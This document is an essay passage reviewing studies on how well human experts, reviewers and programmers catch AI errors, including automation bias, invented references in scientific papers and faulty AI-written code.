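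When the suggestions were right, Dratsch's three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that watched them work with a reliable system would have seen hardly any benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. Like the trial in Pakistan, the experiment compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without advice.

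The aneurysm study does include unaided readings, in which the three groups correctly called about the same number of these scans unremarkable. When shown a false AI finding, the inexperienced readers made that judgment 12 fewer times out of 30, while the most experienced readers' total did not change. Here, experience added the confidence, or the skill, to stick to a correct judgment. With so few readers at each level, however, the pattern could reflect a few individuals.

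It is also unclear why the most experienced readers resisted the AI's errors in one study but often accepted them in the other. One possible reason is that a radiologist can check whether a marked spot on an artery is an aneurysm, while a rating for a whole mammogram offers nothing specific to refute. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's study may also have made readers less wary.

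Distrust of AI does not necessarily help. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Radiologists, unlike doctors with less experience of X-rays, rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as AI. But inaccurate advice made diagnoses less accurate under either label. Some automation bias may therefore be a readiness to follow advice from any source.

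### What warnings can do

Warnings about AI errors help somewhat, even when people already have all the knowledge they need. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. The instructions told some participants that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and told the others the reverse. An AI system suggested a diagnosis for each sample and repeatedly made the same type of error. In an earlier study, people could do the same kind of task well on their own.

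In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students read that the system was wrong 20% of the time, and others read that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read about errors followed fewer of the wrong suggestions. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased made participants less likely to adopt the system's bias in their own later decisions. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. The warning again gave some protection, but people with AI suggestions still made more errors than this group.

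These participants were not experts, and judging which colour predominates is much easier than diagnosing a patient. But everyone knew the rule and could see the cells, so ignorance cannot explain why the system's suggestions misled them. The physicians in Pakistan had received 20 hours of training on AI, yet planted errors still worsened their performance, which also suggests that knowing about a risk in general is not enough to recognise a particular error.

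### How many errors do peer reviewers find?

In classic experiments, journal reviewers missed most of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, even though their task was to find fault and they had no machine to defer to. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

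Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported on 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Each received three papers with nine major and five minor errors of method. On the first paper they found 2.58 of the major errors on average, or 29%. Some reviewers then received training, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference. The averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. (Reviewers have let invented references through as well.)

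Counting the errors reviewers report can make them look less perceptive than they were. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers in a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper had fatal flaws, listing three of them and offering to write more, but no one asked her to. By the experiment's count she had missed five errors, although she had judged the paper correctly and had good reason to stop.

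But stopping early cannot explain all the misses. If it were the main cause, reviewers who rejected a paper should have listed fewer errors than those who did not, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject. Schroter and colleagues found the opposite. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported biased randomization, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. A reviewer who thinks a paper may be publishable has good reason to mention such a problem, so most of the reviewers who did not reject the paper had probably not seen it.

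The minority in that group who did report biased randomization failed at the last step, or at least responded weakly. They found a flaw that can invalidate a trial's results but did not recommend rejection. Some may have thought the authors could repair the paper, which would be reasonable if the problem were wording but less reasonable when patients have already been assigned in a biased way.

Both experiments counted only the planted weaknesses that reviewers reported. Without knowing how often reviewers also objected to sound parts of the papers, we can't calculate how well they distinguished flawed parts from sound ones. Reviewers may also have noticed some of the planted weaknesses and thought them too minor to mention, although that explanation is less convincing for errors that Schroter's team classed as major.

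### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

A reviewer of a paper with nine major errors has many chances to become suspicious, but someone overseeing a good current model has fewer because its errors are rarer. Even on the hard questions of the AA-Omniscience test, Gemini 4 Carbon gives only about five wrong answers in a hundred.

Research on visual search suggests that people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and notes that researchers have found it hard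 to reduce.

If the same rates held for an overseer, a more accurate model would still reduce undetected errors, but by a smaller factor than it reduced errors overall. If 50% of outputs contained errors and the overseer missed 7% of those, 3.5% of all outputs would contain undetected errors. If 1% of outputs contained errors and the overseer missed 30% of those, 0.3% would. Total errors would fall 50-fold, but undetected errors would fall only about 12-fold.

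Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the remedy depends on the cause. An early explanation was that people who rarely see a target raise their threshold for flagging one, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′ in signal detection theory) stays the same. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes instead that people disengage from a task in which almost nothing happens. Rewarding people for flagging might correct a threshold that is too high, but if they have stopped paying attention, it would only produce more false alarms.

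It is less certain whether any of this applies to reading. A baggage screener knows what a gun looks like, but a reader can't tell a false heating value from a true one without comparing it with something else. Reading also involves continuous attention to meaning, which could make the mind less likely to wander, or could take attention away from checking.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that scans stay in view until the expert decides to move on. The same is true of a chatbot's answer. In older experiments on vigilance, by contrast, signals appeared only briefly, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer find it in only three or four of every 1,000 women, and must decide each time how long to keep looking at an image that is probably normal. An overseer who reads one sound answer after another faces much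 the same decision.

The most direct evidence on text comes from a Moses illusion experiment in which Bottoms and colleagues varied how common distorted questions were. Participants caught the errors more often when distorted questions were more common. AI fabrications are probably also harder to catch when they are rare, but the participants were answering short general-knowledge questions, and nobody knows how large the effect would be for an expert reading a long technical answer.

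### Were the experts really looking?

Many of these people may have missed errors because they were in a hurry or were not looking for them. The physicians in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes per case, and their task was to diagnose patients, not to check ChatGPT's work. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Peer reviewers usually work unpaid, between other duties. A careful expert who spent an afternoon on one answer might catch much more.

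In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), people read advertising claims and later rated their truth. Those who had simply read the claims believed repeated ones more than new ones. Asking people to judge whether each claim was true when they first read it removed this effect, without giving them more knowledge.

But Cantor and Marsh's graduate students still missed some errors, even though they had been told to look for them and the errors were underlined. Four of Godlee's five groups of reviewers knew they were in a study, and they found no more weaknesses than the fifth, though knowing about a study is not the same as knowing that a paper contains planted errors. Haste and inattention probably explain many of the misses, but the students' failure to catch underlined errors suggests that they don't explain all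 of them.

The objection also matters less for everyday use than for formal evaluation. An engineer who asks a chatbot for a heating value wants to finish a calculation, and is about as hurried and unsuspicious as the physicians in the trial. Experiments with experts who know they are looking for errors are a better guide to how specialists perform when hired to grade a model's answers.

### Having knowledge and using it

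An expert may miss a fabrication because they lack the relevant knowledge or because they fail to use it. Experiments on the Moses illusion can tell these apart, because the researchers also ask participants about the fact directly. Someone who overlooks Moses in the earlier question but names Noah when asked who built the ark had the knowledge and did not use it. The trial in Pakistan and the peer-review experiments report no such test, so an unknown share of their misses may come from ignorance. Among the studies with real medical images, the aneurysm study comes closest to such a test, because the same readers also judged the same scans unaided.

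Whether experts lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it affects how much further study can help. Suppose an engineer reads ten fabrications about fuels, knows enough to refute eight, and flags five of those eight, for a hit rate of 50%. If the engineer learned the facts behind the other two but still flagged only five-eighths of the fabrications they could refute, the hit rate would rise to about 63%. If the engineer learned nothing new but flagged all eight they could already refute, it would rise to 80%.

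## Why do invented references get past expert readers?

References are a useful test of whether experts use the means they have to catch fabrications, because anyone with a search engine can check in a minute or so whether a cited paper exists. In March 2026, Retraction Watch, a website that follows corrections and retractions in science, reported on a librarian who suspected a problem with a medical paper on mental health after bowel surgery. She searched for all 14 of its references and found that 12 did not exist. The journal's editors presumably knew more about bowel surgery than she did, but they had published the paper.

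Specialists often skip checking references. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about reviewing papers. Of those 30, 77% said they do not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a submission of containing a fake one. Authors are not much more careful, since 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so actual habits may be worse.

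### How a believable reference is put together

A language model that answers without searching writes a reference by producing words that are likely to follow the words before them. Because references have a rigid format, the result usually looks right. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a fabricated reference that a model wrote during a 2025 experiment. The reference credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions".

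The article is invented, but the journal and the three researchers are real. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and the other two have written papers with Schleider. The titles of their real papers share some words with the invented title. The volume number fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume. The DOI, the code that identifies an article online, begins like the journal's other DOIs, although it leads nowhere.

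A clinical psychologist would recognise much more of this than an outsider, and that may make it more convincing, just as people who know the story of the ark can fail to notice that Moses has replaced Noah. Invented references also tend to name well-known people. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied invented references on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. When the names matched real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications than the ones named in comparable real references. None of this proves that specialists are easier to fool, which would take an experiment with both specialists and novices.

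An active field produces more papers than anyone can read, so specialists have little reason to suspect an article just because they have never heard of it. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational linguistics conferences, describes spotting invented references by eye as nearly infeasible outside one's own area of expertise.

Clicking the link in an invented reference can make it more convincing. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 invented references from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a top AI conference. About two-thirds were complete inventions, and most of the rest mixed real and false details. Roughly three in ten carried an identifier belonging to a different, real paper. A reader who follows such a link sees a real paper and may stop there, so a check has to compare the title and authors too. Ansari did the sorting alone, so the exact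 proportions are uncertain.

Some of the 100 could be recognized as fake without looking them up. One accepted paper cited two works by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another cited John Doe and Jane Smith. Anyone who read those reference lists with moderate attention would have noticed the names, so the reviewers probably did not read the lists.

Reviewers may be right not to spend their time checking whether references exist. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 0.39% of the references in new arXiv papers in August 2025 did not exist, or one in 256. At a minute per reference, a reviewer would need more than four hours on average to find one. Reviewers could spend that time checking a paper's methods, which takes knowledge that a librarian or a computer program can't supply, though they also miss most of the errors that researchers plant there to test them.

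### What the audits counted

In the largest audit, Zhao's team extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated between 2020 and August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, two other preprint servers (bioRxiv for biology and SSRN for the social sciences), and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched several databases for each title and counted those it could not match.

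Some reference titles went unmatched even before ChatGPT, because of garbled text or obscure sources. Zhao's team treated that earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the later excess over it as invented references. The method therefore estimates how many references are fake without identifying them. In August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. The widely quoted estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 assumes the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

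Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues looked for individual invented references among the 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. *Fabricated citations*, their May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, reported 4,046 references whose titles matched no publication, spread over 2,810 papers.

Two rates from this audit are easy to confuse. The number of invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Per 10,000 papers, that is a rise from 3.5 to 36. The rate for references is higher because some papers contain several invented ones.

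Zhao's estimate of the rate of invented references in PubMed Central is about 20 times Topaz's. Zhao puts it at 0.27% of references for August 2025, while Topaz's results imply roughly 0.013% for late 2025, based on the audit's average of about 39 verified references per paper. A likely reason for the gap is that Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes in comparing the two audits. Many invented references have neither, so the team would never have examined them. Zhao's excess could also include some real but obscure works, if recent papers cite more of those than older papers did. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two, but Topaz's figure is almost certainly too low.

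Estimates for NeurIPS 2025 differ for similar reasons. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, scanned 4,841 accepted papers. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented references in 51 or 53 papers (their report gives both numbers), about 1% of those scanned. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding many, but it published the full list for others to check.

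The real share is probably higher. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built a program called RefChecker and ran it on accepted papers from NeurIPS and three other computer-science conferences. They counted a reference only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong, and ignored errors in the year or venue. By that measure, about one in 20 NeurIPS papers in 2025 had at least *two* references that were likely invented.

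The NeurIPS board responded to GPTZero's findings in a statement to Goldman (2026) for the *Fortune* article *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board said that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, and that incorrect references in 1.1% of papers would not necessarily invalidate the papers' content. For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. This reasonably explains references that garble a real paper, but it fits less well with the majority that Ansari classed as complete inventions.

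### How often the automated checkers are wrong

Automated checkers raise false alarms too, and they raise many when they scan millions of references. Most of the auditors therefore had people check at least some of what their programs flagged. Besides the survey, Xu's team audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which makes a checker, on a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education.

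| Audit | What people checked | What held up |
|---|---|---|
| *Fabricated citations* | A sample of 500 entries | About 91% of flags |
| Xu and colleagues | All 2,530 flagged references | 739 (29%) |
| Naddaf and Quill | The 100 most suspicious publications | 65 had at least one invalid reference |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 candidate references | 30 (6%) |

The percentages can't be used to rank the programs, because each team applied human judgment at a different stage and to a different standard of proof. They do show why a raw count of flags means little. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) is a warning based on its author's own mistake. The author had reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers could not be resolved, but withdrew the figure after finding that errors in extracting text from PDF files had made real references look invented.

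Not every reference confirmed as invalid comes from an AI system either. In Xu's audit, an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid reference, more than half the 2025 rate of 1.61%. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper about a method called AugMix, apparently because a website's "cite" button supplied it. Checkers also miss invented references, and none of these human checks measured how many.

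### What share do reviewers catch?

An audit of published papers counts only the invented references that nobody caught, so it can't measure what share reviewers catch. Suppose two conferences each publish 50 invented references. If reviewers had already caught 950 at the first conference and none at the second, they caught 95% and 0% of the invented references, but both audits would count 50.

Zhao's team followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references into journals, which came closer to measuring how often reviewers catch invented references. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references in the preprints. The roughly 15% that disappeared is not the reviewers' catch rate, because authors or copy editors may have removed some of them, and because the team could follow only papers that a journal accepted. If a reviewer spotted an invented reference and the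 journal rejected the paper, that catch is missing from the data.

Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work. Naddaf and Quill take this to mean that publishers catch a large proportion. That could be true even if expert readers often miss invented references, provided journals mostly remove them by rejecting whole papers, often for other reasons. Something similar happens on arXiv, where moderators do not audit reference lists. The submissions they rejected still had a much higher rate of invented references than the ones they accepted, although about 79% of the invented references got through.

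### Who notices

Topaz began his audit after missing a fabricated reference himself. He told the Chinese journalist Lin (林, 2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He works on AI, knew that chatbots invent references, and checked all of his. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned a reference that turned out to be fake. The chatbot may have added it after he checked the list, in which case his check could not have caught it.

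Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to his preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference, and that the team had independently verified such suggestions but had included this one by accident during drafting. Cabanac became suspicious without a search because he knew what he had written, but very few readers know any literature that well.

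A specialist reportedly recognised that a supposed book cited in a 2025 report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government had an implausible title. Ansari puts the resulting refund at 98,000 Australian dollars. If the account is accurate, the specialist had reason to doubt the reference because of domain expertise, as the fuel engineer did, and anyone could then have searched for the book.

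People who let invented references into their papers are often less experienced. In Zhao's audit, last-named authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. In PubMed Central the difference was 27%. Newcomers know less of the literature, but they may also use AI more, and they more often write alone or in small teams, where fewer people could catch a mistake. The data can't separate these explanations.

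In court, the other side has a strong motive to check citations. In the 2023 case of the lawyer who relied on ChatGPT, the opposing lawyers told the judge that they could not find several of the cited decisions. There seems to be no count of how often opponents, judges or clerks catch invented citations, though UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a notice that the legal database Westlaw puts on decisions that discuss invented cases. The notice warns that AI tools probably produced the citations.

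Google Scholar can make an invented paper look real, because it creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one non-existent article to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Zhao's team found that the number of such entries is growing. An entry with the right title is therefore not enough, and an overseer has to find the work itself or the journal issue that should contain it, which a librarian knows how to do but a surgeon may not.

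### Are invented references disappearing?

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". There is good evidence that the best models now invent far fewer. In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references. This decline must be due to better AI systems, since the test involved no reviewers or journals.

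But "rarely" does not apply to every model or every request. Queen and Zou call a finding expired once the effect has shrunk to a fifth of its original size, so a rate that started at 55% could still be 11%. They found that some models still invent references, and they list made-up software packages and errors in niche subjects among the problems that have weakened but persist.

Until recently, cheaper models were much less reliable with references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references without requiring them to search. The share classed as fake ranged from 11% for GPT-5 mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both now old models. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classics, and none gave formal references unless asked. In a smaller test of four systems, Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations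 in Large Language Models*, found that invalid citations were more common when the demands for citations were stricter. A person who insists on ten recent references in a narrow field may therefore still get some that do not exist.

The published record does not show a decline yet. Topaz's rate was highest in early 2026, and *Testing Our Foundations* found 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of one education conference, up from 3 the year before. But papers take months to write and publish, so these figures mostly reflect the models of 2025 or earlier. If the headline is right, audits of papers from 2027 should show a decline.

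By then it will be harder to tell why, because journals and conferences have begun to screen submissions. According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero checked more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, and flagged 9,000 for people to examine. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political science journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. She finds them by running plagiarism software and then checking suspicious items by hand.

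Russinovich and colleagues put the computing cost of one scan at about four cents a paper, so screening all 21,575 submissions to the main track of NeurIPS 2025 would have cost less than $900. The human work is the larger burden, since Xu's 2,530 flags took 16 people about a month. The best way to separate the two explanations is to look at submissions. Better models should reduce the number of fake references that arrive at a journal, while screening on arrival mainly reduces the number that it prints. Authors who run a checker before submitting would make the two effects harder to tell apart.

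### Real sources that do not support the claim

None of these checkers would catch a reference to a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. This kind of misuse is much older than chatbots, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Reliable tools for detecting it are still in development.

A support check can depend on domain knowledge even when the source is easy to find. Suppose a model gives coke's heating value as 28.0 million Btu per short ton and cites a real government table that a librarian can find in a minute. The table has one row for coke made from coal and another for petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining that gives off more heat per ton because it contains much less ash. The fuel engineer would know which row to read, but someone who does not know that these are different fuels could read the wrong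 one and conclude that the figure was about right.

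## Does programming experience help reviewers catch faulty or invented code?

An overseer can run code, unlike a reference or a heating value, and some faults then show up at once. A misspelt command stops the program, and a call to a function that doesn't exist produces an error message when the program reaches that line. But a program can run without any error message and still solve the wrong problem, ignore a case that will come up next month, or store passwords where anyone can read them.

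Even early chatbots made few of the mistakes that a computer rejects outright. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) examined the answers that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Of the errors in its code, 2% were invalid syntax, 48% were wrong logic, and 39% were misuse of a function or library, sometimes one that didn't exist.

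### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a steelworks asks an AI system for a function that works out how much heat a delivery of coke will give off. The system writes this in Python:

```python
def heat_content(tons):
    """Heat from a delivery of coke, in million Btu."""
    if tons < 0:
        raise ValueError("weight cannot be negative")
    return tons * 24.8
```

The obvious tests all pass. A delivery of 0 tons gives 0, 1 ton gives 24.8, 10 tons give 248, and a negative weight produces an error. Anyone can confirm in an energy table that 24.8 is the correct value for a short ton, but this steelworks' weighbridge records metric tonnes, for which the value is about 27.3. The function therefore understates the heat in every delivery by about 9%.

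A programmer with 20 years' experience could read every line and find nothing wrong. The clerk who files the delivery slips knows which unit they use, but someone has to think to ask them. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because whoever wrote them would also multiply by 24.8 to calculate the expected answer.

Programmers seem to find this sort of mistake the hardest to diagnose. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models. The respondents found syntax errors the easiest to deal with, but had difficulty with misunderstandings of the request, omitted edge cases and unconfirmed assumptions, such as the one about the ton.

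### What beginners miss

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had completed one introductory programming course. Each student read descriptions of five small tasks and predicted the correct output for three inputs per task. They then read model-written code for each task and predicted what it would actually output. Half of the code was faulty. Students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the pieces of code.

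One task was to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list, and one faulty version reversed the words again at the end. Given "cat" and "dog", the correct output is "god", "tac", but this code returns "dog", "cat". A student who assumes that the code follows the description will answer "god", "tac" for both. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for both at least once when the code did something different from the description, even though the researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs.

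Lack of knowledge also led to false alarms. One student saw a function that called itself, which is a standard technique, and concluded that it would only produce errors.

In *Decoding Logic Errors*, MacNeil, Tran and colleagues (2023) asked 964 students in a first-year course to list any errors in three short functions. Each function was either correct or contained one planted bug. The students identified the bug in 34.5% of the faulty functions and raised no objection to 92.8% of the correct ones. Taken at face value, these rates give a d′ of about 1.1.

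But MacNeil's team counted blank answers about correct functions as right, and many students left the answer blank. Of the 217 non-blank answers about correct functions, 51 (24%) objected to something. The false-alarm rate among students who actually examined the code may therefore have been much higher than 7%.

Beginners do far better once they know the code is wrong. For *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) had 917 students in an introductory course write prompts for a model, then ran the model's code against hidden tests. If the code passed, the system usually planted a small bug in it, so nearly everyone had something to repair. Students saw a failed test case and could keep editing the code or rewording the prompt. They succeeded in about 90% of sessions. The failed test gave them a reason to doubt the code and an example of where it went wrong, neither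 of which Zi's students had.

### More experienced programmers

Experiments that compare novice and experienced reviewers on the same faulty code are hard to find. Kabir's team ran a user study with 12 participants, 11 of them students, who all had between three and eight years of programming experience. Each had 20 minutes to judge answers to Stack Overflow questions, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. They could search the web, run the code and skip unfamiliar topics, yet they overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. MacNeil's first-year students missed 65%, but the two groups judged different errors under different conditions. Kabir's figure also comes from only about 60 ChatGPT answers, some of which were correct.

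*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Its 35 participants ranged from undergraduates to professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of code alone and produced another with a language model's help. The researchers then planted four bugs in each piece and five in a third that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

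| Code | Bugs found | Wrong marks, as a share of all marks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2.4% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with a model | 80.0% | 3.4% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 4 min 8 s |

Familiarity with the code clearly helped, but some of the benefit came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the bugs in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they had produced with the model. Memory would not help them catch a bug the model had written, because they would remember the faulty version.

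Years of professional experience did not help. Each additional year was associated with about 5% more time per bug found, while each extra point on a five-point scale of self-rated programming skill was associated with about 37% less. Each estimate holds the other factor constant, so people with longer careers were slightly slower than others who rated their skill equally, but this doesn't mean that veterans were worse overall. With only 35 participants, a few slow veterans could also have strongly influenced the result. And participants could find every bug by comparing the code with a written description, so the experiment doesn't show who would notice an error like the wrong ton.

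In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software-engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that AI has removed a safeguard. Programmers who didn't understand a system used to be unable to change it successfully. Now a change can pass its automated tests before it reaches the reviewer, and nothing checks whether the reviewer understands it. The behaviour of Oertel's participants supports this. Working with the model saved them about ten minutes, but they did not put noticeably more effort into checking, and ten of them admitted checking the model's code only superficially.

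Spinellis also argues that junior programmers are more at risk, because people with little skill tend to overrate themselves. That is plausible, but Oertel's results suggest that self-assessments are somewhat informative. Participants who rated their understanding of a piece of code one point higher took about 20% less time per bug.

### Security flaws

Insecure code usually does what the user asked for, so trying it out reveals little. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), by Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, long predates AI coding tools but is one of the few studies to test experienced reviewers directly. The researchers hired 30 developers to read a small web application's code for security flaws. Nobody found all seven known flaws, and more experienced reviewers were not clearly more successful. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended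 to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how readily they flagged code.

AI assistance does not seem to make people better at recognising such flaws. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), developers used GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to write security-related code. Copilot could help them produce working code, but many did not realise their final version was insecure, even though they knew the researchers would evaluate its security. Only two developers mentioned security in their prompts.

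Zare and Assal compared novice and experienced developers, with and without Copilot. According to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), Copilot generally had no effect on the security of either group's code. But that comparison concerns the code people wrote, not how well they find flaws in existing code, as reviewers must.

### What sways reviewers

Professionals respond to features of code that don't affect whether it works, such as comments, which are explanatory notes that the computer ignores. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers an AI-written solution to a problem they had already tried to solve. Whether the solution contained comments affected how much of it they adopted, regardless of their expertise.

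In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. They rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when a label said its author was junior rather than very senior. Senior reviewers were not clearly less biased than junior ones. A label saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference.

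Butler's team recorded ratings and counted comments, but did not record how many bugs each reviewer caught. Still, some reviewers initially left no comments on code with planted bugs, so the team made at least one comment compulsory.

Reviewers say they are wary of AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence to approve an AI-written change than a human-written one. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept an AI-written change without further explanation, even if it had passed its automated tests. This extra reluctance had no clear link to their code review experience.

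Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written made no clear difference to their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds generally, reviewers are more likely to accept faulty code when its errors are harder to see.

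Experienced and inexperienced users of AI coding tools get very different results in real projects, though the reason is unclear. In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,953 AI-assisted changes submitted to open-source projects. Changes from the less experienced half of contributors drew 4.5 times as many review comments, and projects accepted them 31% less often.

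Experienced developers may have caught more of the AI's errors before submitting. They may also have chosen easier tasks, or the projects' reviewers may have trusted them more, as Butler's results would suggest. Asdaque's team measured experience by how often people had contributed code on GitHub, so a veteran who had mostly worked elsewhere would count as a novice.

### Packages that do not exist

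Programmers usually rely on packages, which are collections of code that other people share through public registries. A language model can name a package that doesn't exist, just as it can invent a reference, although recent models do this less often.

Checking whether a package exists takes seconds and requires hardly any experience. The programmer can search the registry or try to install the package, which will produce an error message if it doesn't exist.

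But anyone can register an unused package name. If a model keeps inventing the same one, an attacker can publish harmful code under it, and the installation will then succeed. That would probably reassure a novice. The overseer therefore also has to check who published the package, how long it has existed and whether established projects use it. Experience helps because a developer who knows the packages people normally use for a task has reason to suspect an unfamiliar one.

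### What tests and proofs leave to the reviewer

Tests let a reviewer judge code without reading every line, but each test covers only one set of inputs. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* that a worthless repair can pass by producing the expected answers for the tested inputs without fixing the bug for any others.

Formal verification avoids this weakness. A computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers. Huang's team gave programmers faulty programs whose specifications were written as "contracts". A contract for paying money into an account might require the amount to be positive and state that the balance will rise by that amount. If the code subtracts the amount instead, the proof fails, even if nobody thought to test for that error. When a proof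 succeeds, the reviewer can read the contract instead of the code.

As Huang and colleagues note, such a proof shows only that the program satisfies its contracts, and it depends on the proof software being correct. If a contract for the coke function required the result to equal the weight multiplied by 24.8, the proof would succeed even though the steelworks would still have the wrong figures.

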